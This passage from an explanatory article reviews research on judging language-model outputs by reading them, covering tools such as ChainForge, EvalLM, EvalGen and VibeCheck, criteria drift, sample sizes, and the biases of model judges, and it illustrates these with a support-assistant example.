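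Anthropic also argues for reading outputs when a formal test already exists. Its Opus 4.5 model at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found that the scoring rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. The change of setup may account for part of the rise, but the score alone would not have revealed the faults.

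### Tools that structure the reading

*ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) describes a free visual tool that sends many prompts to several models and shows the answers next to each other. In a laboratory study of the tool, 21 people did a task very close to side-by-side inspection. Everyone began with the same answers, in the same order, from three models that had rewritten four blunt emails in a more professional tone. Participants also received two written criteria: the answer should contain only the email, and the email should sound very professional.

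Eight people chose PaLM 2, seven chose GPT-4 and six chose Claude 2. Participants noticed similar features but valued them differently. One praised PaLM 2 for its long emails, while another rejected it because they were too long. The researchers had deliberately written one criterion to count against Claude 2 for adding explanations around its emails, but some participants liked the explanations.

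Sampling noise may explain part of this split, because each person added another email and generated more answers before choosing, so they didn't all read the same outputs. The three models may also have been about equally good, which would make an even split unsurprising. But participants had the same criteria and still ranked them differently, so a written criterion needs a rule for conflicts, such as putting accuracy before brevity.

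About half of the participants never got beyond trying things out. Even some experienced users had trouble turning their ideas into a systematic test. One, a self-rated expert programmer who had done research on image models, built a complete scoring pipeline but ran only one prompt through it. Sessions lasted only 75 minutes, and Arawjo and colleagues think some participants would have added more prompts with more time.

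The researchers also interviewed eight people who had found ChainForge on their own, six of whom used its interface for real work. These six imported their own data and often tested many inputs. One decided that language models weren't reliable enough to clean a column of data, and another concluded that neither of two OpenAI models was good enough for the task. Having real data and a decision to make may help people test systematically, although people who seek out a testing tool are probably more systematic already.

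Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested EvalLM, a tool in which GPT-4 compares outputs on user-written criteria and explains its verdicts. Twelve people each spent 35 minutes improving one prompt with GPT-4's evaluations and 35 minutes improving another by judging the outputs themselves.

| Average per participant | Judging by hand | With GPT-4's help |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs evaluated | 10.1 | 20.4 |
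| Prompts tried | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Confidence in evaluating outputs, out of 7 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Satisfaction with the final prompt, out of 7 | 5.2 | 5.7 |

All the differences except the one in satisfaction were statistically significant. People judging by hand often skipped some of their own criteria and evaluated little more than one output for each prompt they tried, compared with about four when they had help.

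Kim and colleagues did not check whether the final prompts were any better. They decided against using outside judges because participants had set their own goals and an outsider might value different things. The study therefore shows that the tool led people to evaluate more outputs and feel more confident in their verdicts, but not that the verdicts were more accurate. Several participants said they might trust GPT-4's evaluations more than their own, and one worried about being "the person creating the prompt and also evaluating it".

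### Criteria that change during the reading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners use a tool called EvalGen to evaluate a prompt for picking out well-known names and other entities from 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs good or bad while GPT-4 wrote automatic checks, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their marks.

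Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they read. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of failure, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before reading outputs. The study shows that a list written in advance is likely to be incomplete, but nine people working on one task for up to 40 minutes is too little evidence to show that criteria never settle.

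Reading some outputs first can help people choose criteria for judging them. One participant who began by grading outputs discovered rules that weren't in the prompt, and another said the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. Husain and Shankar (2026) similarly complain in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* that testing tools push people towards fully automated tests before they have looked at their data.

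Criteria drift also makes a comparison less fair. Suppose the support developer first requires every answer to mention the exception for sale items. The new, shorter answers often leave it out, and halfway through the developer decides that a link to the policy is enough. That may be sensible, but the developer then judges the later pairs by a different standard from the earlier ones, and the change favours the version the developer hoped would win.

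Choosing a criterion after seeing the results is another way of selecting a lucky one. If two versions are equally good, the new one will win at least six of eight pairs on any one criterion 14% of the time. With three unrelated criteria to choose from, the chance that it does so on at least one is

$$1-(1-0.145)^3\approx 0.37$$

A developer can avoid this problem by using one batch of outputs to find the criteria and a new batch to compare the versions. If the criteria change again, the developer needs to rejudge all the pairs by the new criteria.

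EvalGen's automatic checks were not accurate enough to replace reading the outputs. In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues gave it 16 graded outputs for each of two tasks. For product descriptions, its checks caught 73% of the bad outputs but also rejected 39% of the good ones. For summaries of medical calls, they caught only a third of the bad outputs. GPT-4 wrote these checks, and newer models would probably write better ones.

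### Turning impressions into measurements

In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the qualities people sense when they compare two models. They define a vibe as a trait on which two texts can differ, such as formality or friendliness. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired outputs and proposes traits. Two other models then judge each pair on each trait, scoring it 1, 0 or −1 depending on which output shows more of the trait. The software discards traits on which these judges rarely agree or that barely separate the models being compared. It then tests whether the remaining traits can predict which model wrote an output and which output people preferred.

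Dunlap and colleagues applied VibeCheck to Chatbot Arena votes between Llama 3 and two rivals, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. VibeCheck's traits identified which model wrote an answer about 80% of the time but predicted which answer people preferred only about 60% of the time. A list of ten traits that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the outputs predicted preferences about as well. VibeCheck is therefore much better at describing how two models differ than at predicting which one people will prefer.

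VibeCheck can also miss the most important difference. In an earlier project, people read thousands of answers by humans and ChatGPT and listed the differences between them. VibeCheck found most of these, but not that ChatGPT may make up facts. A developer who relied on VibeCheck might learn that a support assistant had become friendlier but not that it was inventing refund policies.

The 80% figure also shows that hiding the labels may not conceal which model wrote an output. On mathematics problems that both GPT-4o and a large Llama model had solved, the traits identified the model 97% of the time. A reader who knows both styles could probably identify the model often too.

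Itzhak and colleagues used an automated form of vibe-testing in their coding experiment, where a simulated beginner's preferences depended on how the problems were worded. A language model turns a short description of a user into a profile, which is used to rewrite the problems and judge the answers. A correct answer automatically beats an incorrect one. Otherwise the result depends on qualities such as clarity and tone, weighted by how much the simulated user cares about each.

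Personalising the prompts also reversed some of the beginner's preferences between other models. GPT-5.1's win rate against the older GPT-4o rose from 9% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro's against a much smaller Gemma model from 48% to 93%. But personalising didn't change the result between two Qwen models, where the larger won 54% of the time with either kind of prompt.

These results come from language models acting as judges. In the GPT-5.1 comparisons, GPT-5.1 was one of the judges and had also rewritten the prompts, which could have given it an advantage. That can't fully explain the shift, which was also large in the Gemini comparison, where GPT-5.1 wasn't a judge. Six graduate students checked 32 comparisons and agreed with the model judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. This figure probably overstates agreement, because the researchers had selected short pairs on which at least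 two model judges agreed. Only eight of the 32 comparisons used personalised prompts, and their results were inconclusive, so the reversals are plausible but people haven't yet confirmed them.

### Language models as judges

A language model can compare hundreds of pairs in the time a person takes to read a few. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), early research found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. If a model agrees 80% of the time and its disagreements are random, a true win rate of 60% will show up as 56%, and a test will need about 540 pairs instead of 194, which adds little work when software does the reading.

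Some of the disagreements are systematic, however. The same review lists a bias from the order of the answers and judges' preference for their own writing, which later work links to how familiar the text is to the judge. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4 often brought up the level of detail when the criterion was about something else. A judge that did this would unfairly mark down a support assistant tuned to be brief, no matter how many pairs it compared.

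People and model judges also value different things in longer work. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users compared complete data analyses by two anonymous models, and three current language models judged 500 of the same pairs. Users chose the report with more figures 13% more often than the judges did, and the one with more pages 11% more often. The judges leaned towards analyses that had used more software tools, and their explanations stressed validation and consistent numbers. The study had no ground truth, so it doesn't show which group chose the better analyses. Users may have been impressed by charts, and the judges may have rewarded checks that made no difference to the result.

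Agreement figures can make model judges look better than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines the common practice of combining several people's ratings into one label and measuring how often a model matches it. Suppose three people and a model each judge a pair correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of the people will agree with each other 68% of the time. The majority of the three is right about 90% of the time, so the model will agree with the majority 74% of the time and seem better than the people, although it is equally accurate. With a fairer baseline, people did better than the models on all three benchmarks in the study, which included summaries of computer code.

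Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families agreed with people more than one large model. But *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot answers, reports that a majority vote of eight models did worse than one small model trained on human preferences. Running the same judge repeatedly is no safer, because a judge can be very consistent and still agree poorly with people.

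Anthropic recommends using ordinary code for whatever code can check and model judges for the rest. It suggests judging each quality separately, letting the model answer "Unknown", and comparing its verdicts closely with human experts' verdicts. A developer could make that comparison by judging 50 pairs without seeing the model's verdicts. If the developer and the model agree on 40, the true rate of agreement is probably between 67% and 89%, and the developer can read the ten disagreements to see whether the model has a consistent bias.

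### The support assistant again

The developer who read eight pairs and shipped the new version could have used a more careful procedure. None of the studies here compares a complete procedure of this kind with casual reading by checking the verdicts of both against ground truth. Some of its individual steps are much better supported by evidence than others.

Before comparing anything, the developer reads about 20 pairs and writes a criterion. For example, a correct answer beats an incorrect one, and the shorter of two correct answers wins unless it omits something the customer needs. The EvalGen study supports reading outputs before writing the criterion. The advice to keep the criterion unchanged afterwards follows from theory, and nobody seems to have tested whether it leads to better decisions.

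The developer then draws new prompts at random from customers' recent questions, with personal details removed. This step also follows from theory, since the usual sample-size formulas assume a random sample. The logs of educators' chatbots give it some indirect support, because the builders' own tests missed most of the ways users tried to misuse the chatbots.

A short script can hide the labels and put the new version on the left in exactly half of the pairs. Researchers have tested how order affects model judges, and medical trials provide direct evidence for blinding, but nobody has tested blinding on developers judging their own tuned models. Developers will still be able to recognize the new version by its shorter outputs. The developer could therefore ask a colleague who doesn't know the purpose of the change to read the pairs, and could compare lengths with a word count.

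Sampling several answers to each prompt shows how reliable the assistant is. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time. But someone who can read only a fixed number of answers learns more from new prompts than from repeats. The developer can therefore generate three answers per prompt, use software to check all of them for length and wrong refund periods, and read one chosen at random. The argument for splitting the work this way is mathematical, and is supported by measurements of how much models' answers vary.

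The developer also decides in advance how many pairs to read. Sixty pairs would take nearly two hours at the original pace. If a fifth are ties, about 48 decisive pairs remain, which is usually enough to detect a true win rate of 70% but not one of 60%. The mathematics is well established, and researchers have tested planned stopping rules by resampling real human judgments. The developer might reasonably read fewer pairs if the edit is easy to undo.

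A separate set of prompts for catching regressions should include requests the assistant ought to refuse, questions about guarantees the shop doesn't offer, and cases where a short answer could mislead. Anthropic advises testing both when a behaviour should occur and when it shouldn't. For web search, its engineers used questions that needed a search and questions that Claude could answer without one. The evidence for keeping such a set comes from case reports, such as the one about Claude Code's 100-word limit. It takes about 60 answers without a failure to make a 5% failure rate unlikely, so software will have to do much of this checking.

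If the new version wins, the developer confirms the result on prompts that played no part in choosing it. This matters most after trying several edits, because of the winner's curse. Hu and Tang tested this step directly with unused questions, and it worked on average, although in their experiment a model was rewriting its own instructions. If the developer reads the answers and edits the prompt in response, the next version will need new confirmation prompts.
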